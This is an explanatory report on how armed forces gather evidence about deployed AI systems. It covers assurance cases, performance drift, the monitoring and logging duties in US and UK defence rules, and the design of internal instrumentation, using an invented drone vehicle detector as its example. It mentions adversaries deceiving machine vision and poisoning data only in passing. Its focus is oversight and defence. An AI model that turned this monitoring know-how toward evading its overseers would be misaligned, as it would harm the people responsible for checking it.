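# Evidence from deployed defence AI systems: instrumentation, monitoring and interpretability

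## Why is testing before deployment not enough?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, steer uncrewed craft, and help headquarters staffs make plans. Before a system enters service, it goes through test and evaluation (T and E), in which testers collect data on how it behaves under stated conditions and evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. Testers can cover only a fraction of the situations an AI system will meet, and their results can go out of date quickly because the enemy, the model and, in some systems, the stored memory change after the test. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from the system in use. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, holds that dedicated operational tests alone cannot cope with the complexity of AI models.

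### Three kinds of system

A perception model detects objects in sensor data, such as video frames or radar returns. The best-known military examples come from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to search drone footage. Mande and Allen's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS, 2026) describes the targeting platform that grew out of it. Models label potential targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box on the user's screen, and the user can then compare weapons and order a strike from the same interface. US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

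An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and carries it out with nobody at the controls. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes two that the US military has developed: Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that launches from the side of a ship, and Whiplash, a jet ski turned into a weapon. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), such systems shift responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

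A language-model agent is a text-producing model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the Department launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) starts from that launch. A plan is harder to check than a box drawn on an image. In an experiment that Air Force speakers described in September 2025, an AI planning aid produced a course of action in 10 seconds, while a human took 16 minutes, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that one type of mistake was proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

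### The assurance case

Engineers set out their grounds for trusting a system in an assurance case. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines this as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a specific operational context. Its claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Its evidence is what people have observed of the system that bears on those claims. Its argument explains why observations from one set of conditions support a claim about the system as troops will use it.

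*LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that the claims in a large case form a hierarchy. Test results support the lowest claims, which serve as evidence for the claims above them, up to a single claim at the top. Engineers in aerospace, rail, the car industry and health care already work this way.

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. As Tate puts it, "A pile of evidence is not an argument." Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, gave an example in 2021, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about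 25 percent of the time", while its confidence scores were 90 percent.

The first results were good evidence that the program could recognise one missile, through one sensor, from one angle. The broader claim that it recognises missiles assumes that the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles make no difference, which turned out to be false. Simpson blamed the training data, but three conditions changed at once, so the episode does not show which of them made the program perform worse. His figures are also rounded and come without counts.

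The narrower claim would have remained valid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends limiting claims this way from the start, with a top-level claim that names the model version, task and operating conditions, and a case that lists the changes or observations that call for fresh validation.

### An invented example: the vehicle detector

The vehicle detector is an invented example. An army flies small reconnaissance drones, each with a camera and a perception model. The model draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle and attaches a score between 0 and 1. An analyst on the ground accepts or rejects each box, and accepted boxes go to a targeting cell. The model does not learn in flight, but the manufacturer retrains it every few months.

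The army has set an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it has designed the system to perform acceptably and shown that it does. The vehicle detector's ODD is daylight, clear or hazy air, no snow on the ground, heights of 300 to 1,500 metres, and open or lightly wooded farmland. In the acceptance trial, the testers parked 1,000 vehicles and flew over them. Because they had parked the vehicles themselves, they had the ground truth, meaning the actual facts, established independently of the system being tested. The detector found 920 of the 1,000 vehicles.

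The owner of this system has four claims to support:

1. The detector finds at least 90 percent of the military vehicles in view, and few of its boxes fall on anything else.
2. Crews rely on it only inside the ODD, and someone notices when conditions have left it.
3. The army knows why the detector makes its errors, well enough to predict where more of them will occur.
4. The analyst really judges each box and does not simply confirm it.

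The trial provides evidence mainly about the first. It could provide only weak evidence about the fourth, because analysts in a trial know that testers are watching and aren't under the time pressure of war. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A human was in the loop, but the detector's hit rate can't show whether he was exercising judgement.

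### Why test results age

A trial can cover only a small part of the ODD. Suppose the testers of the vehicle detector distinguish two kinds of weather, five bands of height, eight compass bearings, three camera tilts, twelve types of vehicle, four degrees of concealment and five kinds of background. That makes 57,600 combinations. A trial with 1,000 vehicles, each seen once, covers fewer than 2 percent of them. The list also leaves out dust, shadow, damage and any other factor the testers didn't think to include.

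Testers of conventional equipment also cannot test every condition, so they sample some points and interpolate between them, which works if performance changes smoothly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that this fails for machine learning because small variations in the input often cause chaotic changes in the output, and testers have no underlying theory for deciding when they can interpolate. Tate adds that testers do not know all the relevant factors.

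Even the conditions that the trial did cover can mislead, because an overall score depends on the mix. Of the 1,000 vehicles, suppose the testers flew over 800 in clear air and the detector found 760 of them (95 percent), and over 200 in haze, where it found 160 (80 percent). The overall rate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92

and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 90.3 to 93.7 percent, so the first claim looks safe. Now the unit moves to a river valley in autumn, where 70 percent of flying hours are hazy:

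0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

The claim is false even though the model is the same and the valley is inside the ODD. The confidence interval did not show the problem because it measures only sampling error within the trial's mix of weather. The army has no figure for snow.

Real figures show larger gaps than the invented ones. Katie Livingstone, writing for Air Force Times in 2026, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven's models have changed since then, but the figures still show that accuracy in some conditions can be far below the average.

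A shift like the one in the river valley is a case of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, environment or behaviour that can make earlier test evidence obsolete. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), by a National Academies committee advising the US Air Force, points out that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field; developers train and test them before deployment. Drift in such a model comes from changes in what its sensors observe. Manson describes drift as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use, which wrongly suggests that most models wear out.

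The data used with a model also go out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Sources who had heard preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence, and former military officials blamed people, not AI. When Livingstone wrote, the Pentagon had given no official explanation. If those accounts are right, no test of a model's accuracy would have caught the error, because the error was in a record that users assumed was correct.

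Unlike the weather, an enemy deliberately looks for conditions in which a model performs badly. Ukrainian decoys routinely trick Russian drone operators into wasting munitions on fake rocket launchers, and Breaking Defense reports that machine-vision algorithms have proven even easier to deceive. Colonel Spahr, discussing Raven Sentry, an AI warning tool that US analysts used in Afghanistan, recalled that Iraqi insurgents learned to burn tyres to degrade the optics of American aircraft. According to The Decoder, he expects future opponents to trick AI systems and corrupt their data in similar ways. This undermines the statistics of a trial, because a trial estimates average performance over conditions that the testers chose, while in war the opponent chooses some of the conditions and has every reason to choose the worst. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*,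 therefore want testers to compare how fast adversaries can find a new way to exploit a system with how fast its owners can counter it.

When conditions change or the enemy adapts, the obvious response is to retrain the model, but the retrained version is, strictly speaking, a system that the original testers never saw. In early 2022 the US targeting cell that supported Ukraine found that its Maven models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. Manson recounts how staff gathered new satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, which improved the models. The National Academies committee heard from speakers that performance can change significantly with every update to a fielded model. It calls for regression testing after retraining, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. An army that retrains a model overnight has to decide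 how much of this testing it can do in the same night.

Some systems change without an update because they accumulate state. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the picture of surrounding ships for a naval task group across changes of watch. It carries forward its earlier inferences mixed with actual observations, so a relieving officer cannot tell them apart. This retained information affects what the agent does next, but none of it existed when testers examined the system. Because the software version has not changed since the test, nothing in current practice triggers a retest. Richard and colleagues draw on a review of 240 documented test practices and a dozen interviews, but they acknowledge that they mostly infer the problem from the properties of agents and have not demonstrated it by experiment. The inference seems sound to the extent that memory affects behaviour,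 which is the reason for giving an agent memory.

### What evidence from use can add

Trials are still necessary. The 80 percent rate in haze is a trial result, and without it nobody could have worked out how the river valley would affect the detector. But the assurance case has to stay true after the trial ends. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence and changes that people manage at their own pace. Autonomous AI strains all of these assumptions. Practice has been slow to adjust. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) examined 112 studies of AI safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, and found that at most 10 percent linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

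Three sources can supply evidence from a system in use, and each helps answer a different question. Suppose the vehicle detector puts a box around a combine harvester on a hazy morning.

Instrumentation is the hardware and software that record what a system senses, computes and does. The army's log contains the video frame, the drone's height of 1,400 metres, the box, its score of 0.91, and the analyst's acceptance of it after two seconds. Porter and colleagues recommend building such recording into the system, so that exercises and real missions yield data that testers could not otherwise get. The log does not show that the object was a harvester, and finding that out requires ground truth from another source.

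Monitoring means checking a system in use, repeatedly or continuously, against a stated expectation, to find out whether its behaviour and surroundings are still acceptable. Here the expectation comes from the trial, in which 20 percent of the vehicles appeared in haze. The army has set an alarm at 40 percent, and this month's figure is 70 percent. The alarm shows that the trial no longer gives good grounds for relying on the detector in present conditions, although the detector may still be working well. Tate warns that a monitor's interactions with the system's main functions also add complexity and create a need for further testing.

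Interpretability covers methods for finding out how and why a model's inputs and internal states produce its outputs. Tate argues that this matters to testers because, if a system behaves well for sound reasons, those reasons should still hold in conditions that no trial has covered. His example is PilotNet, a self-steering system from the chip maker NVIDIA. An analysis of which pixels most affected its steering showed that the road surface had almost no influence and that the system relied on features marking where the road was not. A tester who knows this can guess that roads without clear edges will cause trouble, before anyone tests the system on them.

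For the harvester, a similar analysis might show that the score came largely from the parallel tracks in the stubble behind the machine. If further testing confirms this, the army can expect false alarms at every harvest, including over farms where it has never flown a trial.

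## What evidence do military rules ask for?

The United States and the United Kingdom have both published rules for military AI that require their forces to monitor systems in service and document the data behind them. They place weaker requirements on explaining how the systems work, and neither country's rules give a number for how often to check a system or how far its performance may fall.

### The American test manual

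In the US Department of Defense (DoD), directives set policy, manuals give procedures for carrying it out, and guidebooks only offer advice. The central rule of DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) cites the directive's edition of 25 January 2023 and requires test planners to comply with it wherever it applies. The vehicle detector only draws boxes for an analyst, so it is probably not a weapon system in the directive's sense, but the manual would cover it.

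The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system does its job in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which checks how well it survives attack and destroys targets. It applies to the armed services and every other part of the department, but the director of operational testing can approve exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list.

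Much of the compulsory evidence concerns data. Developers train the model on one dataset, tune it on a second and check the finished model on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers must also hold an independent dataset that the developers never see. It shares no items with the other three and includes examples unlike the training data. For the vehicle detector, this would prevent the manufacturer from adjusting the model to the images the army will judge it on. Programmes must also write data cards, which describe how people collected and processed each dataset, and model cards, which state what the model can do and where it fails.

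Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and must track versions of the data and the model. After an overnight retraining like the one Manson described for Ukraine, an investigator could use this record to establish which model was running on a given day.

Several duties in the US Department of Defense's manual continue after fielding. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Test organisations must document unexpected outcomes in operations and make it possible to detect data drift promptly. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version of the model.

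These duties fit the detector's move to the hazy river valley quite well. The army would need a written trigger, and its alarm at 40 percent haze could serve as one. But the manual has no default value, and its text would allow a programme to set the alarm at 90 percent, where it would not have gone off in the valley.

Testers must evaluate interpretability, which the manual defines as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions. They must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions and recognise unexpected behaviour, including when the system leaves the conditions it is meant to work in. There is no pass mark, so a programme would meet the duty to evaluate even if its testers reported that analysts have no idea why the detector draws its boxes.

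The manual instructs testers to collect data on how a system perceives its environment, processes logic and carries out its tasks. This is the closest it comes to requiring instrumentation, and it does not specify which signals to record or how long to keep the data. The department's 2025 developmental-test guidebooks, one on autonomous systems and one on AI-enabled systems, discuss technical methods in more detail, but programmes do not have to follow them.

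The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to extend it to cover both once test procedures for them mature. Until then, language-model agents like those planned for Agent Network fall outside the department's most specific test rules.

### The January 2026 memorandum

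Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes its main provisions. The department's chief AI officer must arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

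Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, attributes two passages to the test manual that do not appear in its published text, so these quotations from the memorandum also deserve some caution. If they are accurate, the board's power could extend to much of the manual, which is departmental policy, but not to the testing duties that Congress has written into law. Courtney was still treating the manual as the governing test rule in April 2026.

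The 30-day target is much shorter than current authorisation times. According to Courtney, the services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to authorise software for their networks. If a vendor released a new model every four months and authorisation took five, the services would clear each model a month after its successor came out. To meet the target, they would have to approve models with much less evidence from before deployment, which would leave more problems for monitoring to catch afterwards.

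In the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025, Congress also gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the security and governance of AI. It called for a team, to be set up by June 2026, to develop a department-wide framework for assessing models, with performance standards and testing procedures.

Common standards would fill a gap. Courtney reports that each service's test authority now decides for itself which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample it needs and which adversarial tests to run. If the Air Force has certified a model that monitors aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy does not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case.

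### The British directive

The main British document is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited by its number, JSP 936. The ministry published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report from the Responsible AI Senior Officers who oversee AI in each part of the ministry, describes JSP 936 as the more detailed policy that followed.

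Part 1 is the directive, and Part 2 is guidance. Part 2 is not currently public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool for defence project teams. The Defence AI Centre has published separate guidance, the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. The law firm Burges Salmon says it indicates how the ministry expects developers to produce evidence in practice.

Paragraph 3 of Part 1 defines "must" as a compulsory requirement and "should" as good practice that teams ought to apply as far as possible. The directive covers more than the American manual because it expressly includes reinforcement learning, tools that develop courses of action, and some uses of language models. It would therefore apply to a British planning agent.

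Paragraph 99 requires the executive board of each major budget-holding organisation in the ministry to send a statement of AI ethical assurance every year to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials. The statement must be based on "appropriate, auditable evidence". The directive doesn't define "auditable", but the word implies that someone outside the project can trace the statement back to the data. If a board states that crews use the vehicle detector only inside its ODD, an auditor would want flight logs that show the weather and the height. Because the statement is annual and covers a whole organisation, it is a poor way to detect that one model has started to fail.

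Under paragraph 179, people must monitor the operational environment to make sure that the system stays within its ODD. Under paragraph 180, they must also monitor the system's performance to make sure that it remains acceptable.

The river valley shows why a force needs to check both the ODD and performance. Haze is inside the detector's ODD, so a check under paragraph 179 would find nothing wrong, even though the hit rate had dropped from 92 to 84.5 percent. Only a performance check would reveal the drop, and that check needs ground truth, which is scarce in war. In snow, the force could tell from the weather report that the detector had left its ODD, without first having to count missed vehicles.

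Both paragraphs require monitoring at an "appropriate rate" and give no number. A unit that compares its flights with the ODD daily would notice snow within a day, and one that does so monthly might fly over snow for four weeks, but either could call its rate appropriate. A single number would not suit every system, since a sensible interval for a missile-warning system would be absurd for personnel software. Without one, though, an auditor has nothing to measure compliance against unless the project has written down its own figure. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* makes a related complaint, that the requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

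Paragraph 180 adds that when AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject-matter expert "should" make additional checks of its output. This paragraph therefore recommends the analyst's review of each box but does not require it, whereas the monitoring is compulsory.

Under paragraph 91, if monitoring shows an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds, its owners must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The paragraph makes no exception for operations in progress, although paragraph 93 says ethical risks may sometimes need to be traded off against military requirements. The duty to withdraw a system depends on someone having set the bounds beforehand. Paragraph 76 supports this by requiring clear performance targets and evidence that the system meets them, to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the army had set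 90 percent as the lowest acceptable hit rate, it would have to withdraw the detector, because the valley figure is lower.

Paragraph 167 recommends, but does not require, that designers give models "context appropriate interpretability", meaning that the models are transparent, explain their output suitably and express their uncertainty in terms the people concerned can understand. The UK Ministry of Defence does require understanding. One of its five principles, repeated in paragraph 49, is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. A team could try to meet that requirement through training and test reports, even if the model offers no explanations. Paragraph 60 accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision.

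The rules on data are stricter. Paragraph 161 requires teams to assure and record the provenance of data from collection until the AI takes it in. Paragraph 202 requires the same care from suppliers, partly to catch vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted. When developers update a model, paragraph 172 requires them to test old behaviours as well as new ones. The compulsory record ends when the data enters the model, and the directive, like the American manual, does not list what a system in service must log about its own processing.

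Even the directive's "must" requirements are not absolute. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Paragraphs 17 and 18 let a project tailor requirements it cannot meet if it assesses and manages the added risk. An auditor who finds an unmet requirement should therefore expect to find a risk assessment for it.

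The ministry issued version 1.1 of the directive in November 2024 and has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. NATO may eventually add requirements. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the ministry issued this version.

### Two assessments of the rules

Rules can be clear in principle and still leave a project team unsure what to write down. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this problem in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They worked through the planning documents the pathway requires for two hypothetical programmes. One was an AI tool that combines optical, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The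 other, which served as a control, was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison would show whether any vagueness in the rules came from the pathway in general or from its treatment of AI, in which case it would affect only the targeting tool.

For each programme, the analysis covered five areas: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. Guidance counted as "explicit" if it gave a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful. For the targeting tool, guidance on testing was explicit and guidance in the other four areas was partial. For the flight planner, the existing rules were generally sufficient.

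Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to link each release to the data, training settings and model weights that produced it. Without that link, a team investigating a targeting error might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised model. They also found no standard criteria for detecting drift or deciding when to retrain, so a programme might treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

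These are one analyst's judgements about invented programmes, and they cover only the planning phase. The study's list of documents leaves out Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09. The manual applies to every acquisition pathway and requires programme managers to set triggers for new tests, so the duty that Lugo and Davis missed does exist, although each programme still chooses its own thresholds. The "explicit" grade for testing looks too generous if only binding rules count, because it depends on supplementary guidance from the department's chief AI office. The pathway's core instructions are less specific about how to judge a model whose behaviour varies with conditions.

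Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow assessed the British directive in *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (2026). In a structured interpretive review, they worked through the requirements of Part 1, asked what would make each one difficult to apply, and grouped the difficulties into eight areas. The paper's abstract lists the adequacy of evidence and argument first. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written digest of the paper, lists evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations among the eight. According to the digest, Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability to work in practice.

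A review of this kind can show that a requirement is open to several readings, but finding out how often that causes problems in real projects would require examining their assurance files. Still, the concern it raises about adequacy is consistent with the directive, under which the risk owner must judge whether the evidence is adequate but has no common scale for doing so.

### From requirement to evidence

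The table applies the main requirements to the vehicle detector. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the rules mostly don't specify what form the evidence should take.

| Requirement | Source and force | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assurance statement | UK Ministry of Defence, para. 99: must | Trial data, flight logs and monitoring reports that an outsider can trace to each claim |
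| Check that conditions stay inside the ODD | UK Ministry of Defence, para. 179: must | Light, weather, snow cover, height and terrain for each flight, compared with the ODD at a written interval |
| Monitor performance | UK Ministry of Defence, para. 180: must | Hit rates and false-alarm rates from objects that someone has identified independently |
| Withdraw a system outside acceptable bounds | UK Ministry of Defence, para. 91: must | A limit set in advance, the date the detector crossed it, the order to stop and the review |
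| Record data provenance | UK Ministry of Defence, paras. 161 and 202: must | Source, date, sensor, labeller and processing steps for every training and test image |
| Make models interpretable | UK Ministry of Defence, para. 167: should | Explanations and uncertainty scores, with tests of whether analysts understand them |
| Evaluate interpretability | US Department of Defense, para. 3.3: must | Trials of how well analysts predict the detector's errors and notice odd behaviour |
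| Set triggers for new tests after fielding | US Department of Defense, para. 3.7: must | A written threshold, such as 40 percent haze, and a record of each time the detector crossed it |
| Document unexpected outcomes and detect drift | US Department of Defense, para. 4.3: must | An entry for the combine harvester with its video frame and model version, and regular comparisons of new images with trial images |

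## What should a defence AI system record about itself?

Neither the American nor the British rules list the signals that a system must log about its own processing. The US test community uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording an autonomous system's perception, reasoning and planning, as well as its outward behaviour, so that testers can find out why it acted as it did.

Much of the thinking comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed comparing a system's behaviour, including behaviour measured inside it, with an independent standard of correct behaviour, which software testers call an oracle. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V)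 of Autonomous Systems*, defined cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that make a system autonomous. They compared it to measuring temperature, pressure or voltage inside a machine.

A designer could instead build the system to report its own reasons. Haugh and colleagues call this promising, but checking that the reports are true would still require internal measurements.

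Cognitive instrumentation then entered official guidance. An online course for US acquisition staff included it from September 2019, according to Tate, and slides from a National Academies event in 2021 advised designers to support it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives it a section and recommends building the instruments into the system, so that they capture data in operation as well as in testing. The guidebook's web page, which uses the department's newer name, Department of War, lists cognitive instrumentation among its best practices.

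### Working backwards from the claim

*T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020), a briefing on electronic warfare, describes IDA's method for deciding what a system should record. Engineers start with the assurance case, rather than with whatever is easy to log, and identify the evidence it will need. They then work out which measurements over time would produce that evidence, which instruments can take those measurements, and what infrastructure the instruments need, such as telemetry or an onboard recorder.

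One of the claims about the vehicle detector is that crews rely on it only inside its ODD. For the height limits, the steps would be:

- Claim: crews rely on the detector only between 300 and 1,500 metres above the ground.
- Argument: if the drone was between those heights whenever an analyst accepted a box, crews kept to this limit.
- Evidence: a list of every acceptance, with the drone's height at that moment.
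- Measurement: height above the ground, several times a second.
- Instrument: a laser altimeter, or a satellite position fix combined with a terrain map.

The drone's barometric altimeter estimates height above sea level, but the ODD limits height above the ground. Over a plateau 400 metres high, a reading of 600 metres means that the drone is only 200 metres above the ground, which is outside the ODD. An army that logged only the altimeter reading, because the drone already carries the instrument, could collect years of data that do not help to test its claim.

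The method also applies to claims about a system's decisions. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that is meant to avoid crashing into trees. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to detect it, recognise it as a tree, treat it as impassable or plan a path around it. Or it may have hit the tree to avoid something worse, which could be a sound decision. Counting collisions doesn't distinguish these cases, so testing a claim about the vehicle's decisions requires instruments inside the system.

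### What to record at each step

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides machine decision-making into perception, reasoning and action selection. It acknowledges that some AI systems have no clean boundaries between these stages. Where the boundaries exist, they are good places to record, because a tester can then see each stage's inputs and outputs.

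The raw sensor data are the camera frames and laser ranges before any software has interpreted them. They show whether the tree was visible to the sensors. The detections are the perception software's interpretations of those data, for example "tree trunk, 40 metres ahead, confidence 0.45". If the truck acts only on detections above 0.5, the log should still include the weaker ones. Otherwise a tree detected with low confidence would look the same in the log as one the software missed completely.

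The world model is the information the truck uses to make decisions, such as the position and speed of nearby objects and the truck's own state. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world model, which conflicts with the facts, from an incomplete one, which leaves out something the system needs. For example, a vehicle might measure its wheels' grip correctly but still brake badly on ice because its world model doesn't include temperature or recent weather. Testers may find a record of the world model hard to judge, since a machine's world model is usually very unlike a person's.

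The next record covers the options the truck's software compared, such as stopping, driving round the tree or pushing through, with the score for each and the reason the others were rejected. The log should then contain both the chosen command and what the truck did, because a brake can fail after a correct decision.

These records matter because the cause of an outward event can lie in any stage. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before the investigation had finished, Sparrow and colleagues wrote that the car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or identified the hazard and left the response to the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board later established that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a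 pedestrian.

The log should also include operator inputs. If a warning system works but the operator misses the warning, the result can look like a machine failure. For the vehicle detector, the army would record which boxes were on the analyst's screen, when they appeared, and what the analyst did with each.

Finally, every log entry needs a time and the version of the software and model that produced it. Richard and colleagues note that, in current testing, evidence is treated as valid until somebody declares a configuration change. If the system automatically logs its version and settings, such as the score threshold, undeclared changes will also appear in the log. For a language-model agent, the log must also include memory and tool calls.

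### One missed truck, four possible causes

The Department of Defense expects embedded instruments to help testers distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and sensor or hardware problems. Suppose the vehicle detector misses a truck at 1,400 metres, so no box appears on the analyst's screen. A patrol later confirms that the truck was there. Any of the four causes would produce the same result, so an outside observer can't tell from the screen which one was responsible.

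An investigator with the right records has a log containing the camera frame, the model's raw output (including boxes that scored below the display threshold of 0.5), the boxes that the software sent to the screen, and the version numbers. The investigator can also run the saved frame through the same model again on the ground. The table uses invented scores to show what each cause might look like.

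| Cause | Saved frame | Model's raw output | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: condensation on the lens | Blurred all over | Nothing above 0.10 | Other frames from the flight are blurred too, and the model finds the truck in a sharp image from a second drone |
| Coding error: the display software discards boxes near the right edge | Sharp | A box on the truck, scored 0.88 | The box is missing from the list sent to the screen, and such losses began with the latest software version |
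| Inadequate algorithm: the model shrinks each frame to a third of its width and height | Sharp, with a truck 15 pixels long | A box scored 0.12 | The score rises to 0.84 when the model receives that part of the frame at full size |
| Missing training data: the truck is under a type of camouflage net that the training set lacks | Sharp, with a truck 15 pixels long | A box scored 0.12 | The score stays low at full size, and a model retrained on netted trucks finds new examples |

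The investigator can identify the wet lens and the coding error fairly directly from the records. The shrunken frame and the unfamiliar net produce the same score, so the investigator has to experiment to tell them apart. Even then, it may be unclear whether the training data or the algorithm was at fault, because a better algorithm might have recognised netted trucks from the existing data. Sparrow and colleagues also expect that separating these two causes may take trials with different algorithms and samples of the data.

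The right remedy depends on what caused the fault. Retraining the model will not help if the army missed a truck because of the wet lens or the display software. Some faults cannot be fully fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast vehicles, engineers built it wrong and should be able to fix it. With slow vehicles, a higher detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real targets, so the owner has to choose a balance. A stationary vehicle may look the same to the radar as a background object, and no change to the software will help.

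A log of internal states also does not by itself explain a system's behaviour. Haugh and colleagues point out that a complete description of a network's state is usually too complex for a person to understand, while too few measurements won't support any explanation. In their example, an explanation has to get from a list of the weights in layer 17 to the finding that a system recognises cats by their ears and colouring. In the case of the net, the records and experiments show that the model fails on netted trucks, but not which visual features it was relying on.

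### How much to keep

The investigator could examine the missed truck only because someone had kept the frame. Keeping every frame is expensive. A colour frame in 1080p, a common high-definition format, has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three bytes each, or about 6.22 megabytes (MB). At 30 frames a second, an hour of uncompressed video takes

6.22 MB × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 670,000 MB, or about 670 gigabytes (GB).

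If the detection data for each frame take 2 kilobytes (KB), the same hour takes

2 KB × 30 × 3,600 = 216,000 KB, or 216 MB.

For a six-hour flight, the drone would need about 4 TB of storage for the video and 1.3 GB for the detections, which is about 3,100 times less.

The model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can take even more space. If an early layer produces 64 two-byte values for each point on a 960 × 540 grid, that layer alone would generate about 66 MB per frame, more than ten times the size of the frame. Keeping the frame and the exact model, and recomputing the activations when someone needs them, saves space. This works if the same input reliably gives the same result. If the system carries information over from earlier frames, the recorder must save that state as well.

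These costs favour storing data in tiers. The army would record small data items on every flight, including detections, position, height, operator inputs, times and versions. It would save full frames only around selected events. On a few test flights, it would record everything the hardware allows.

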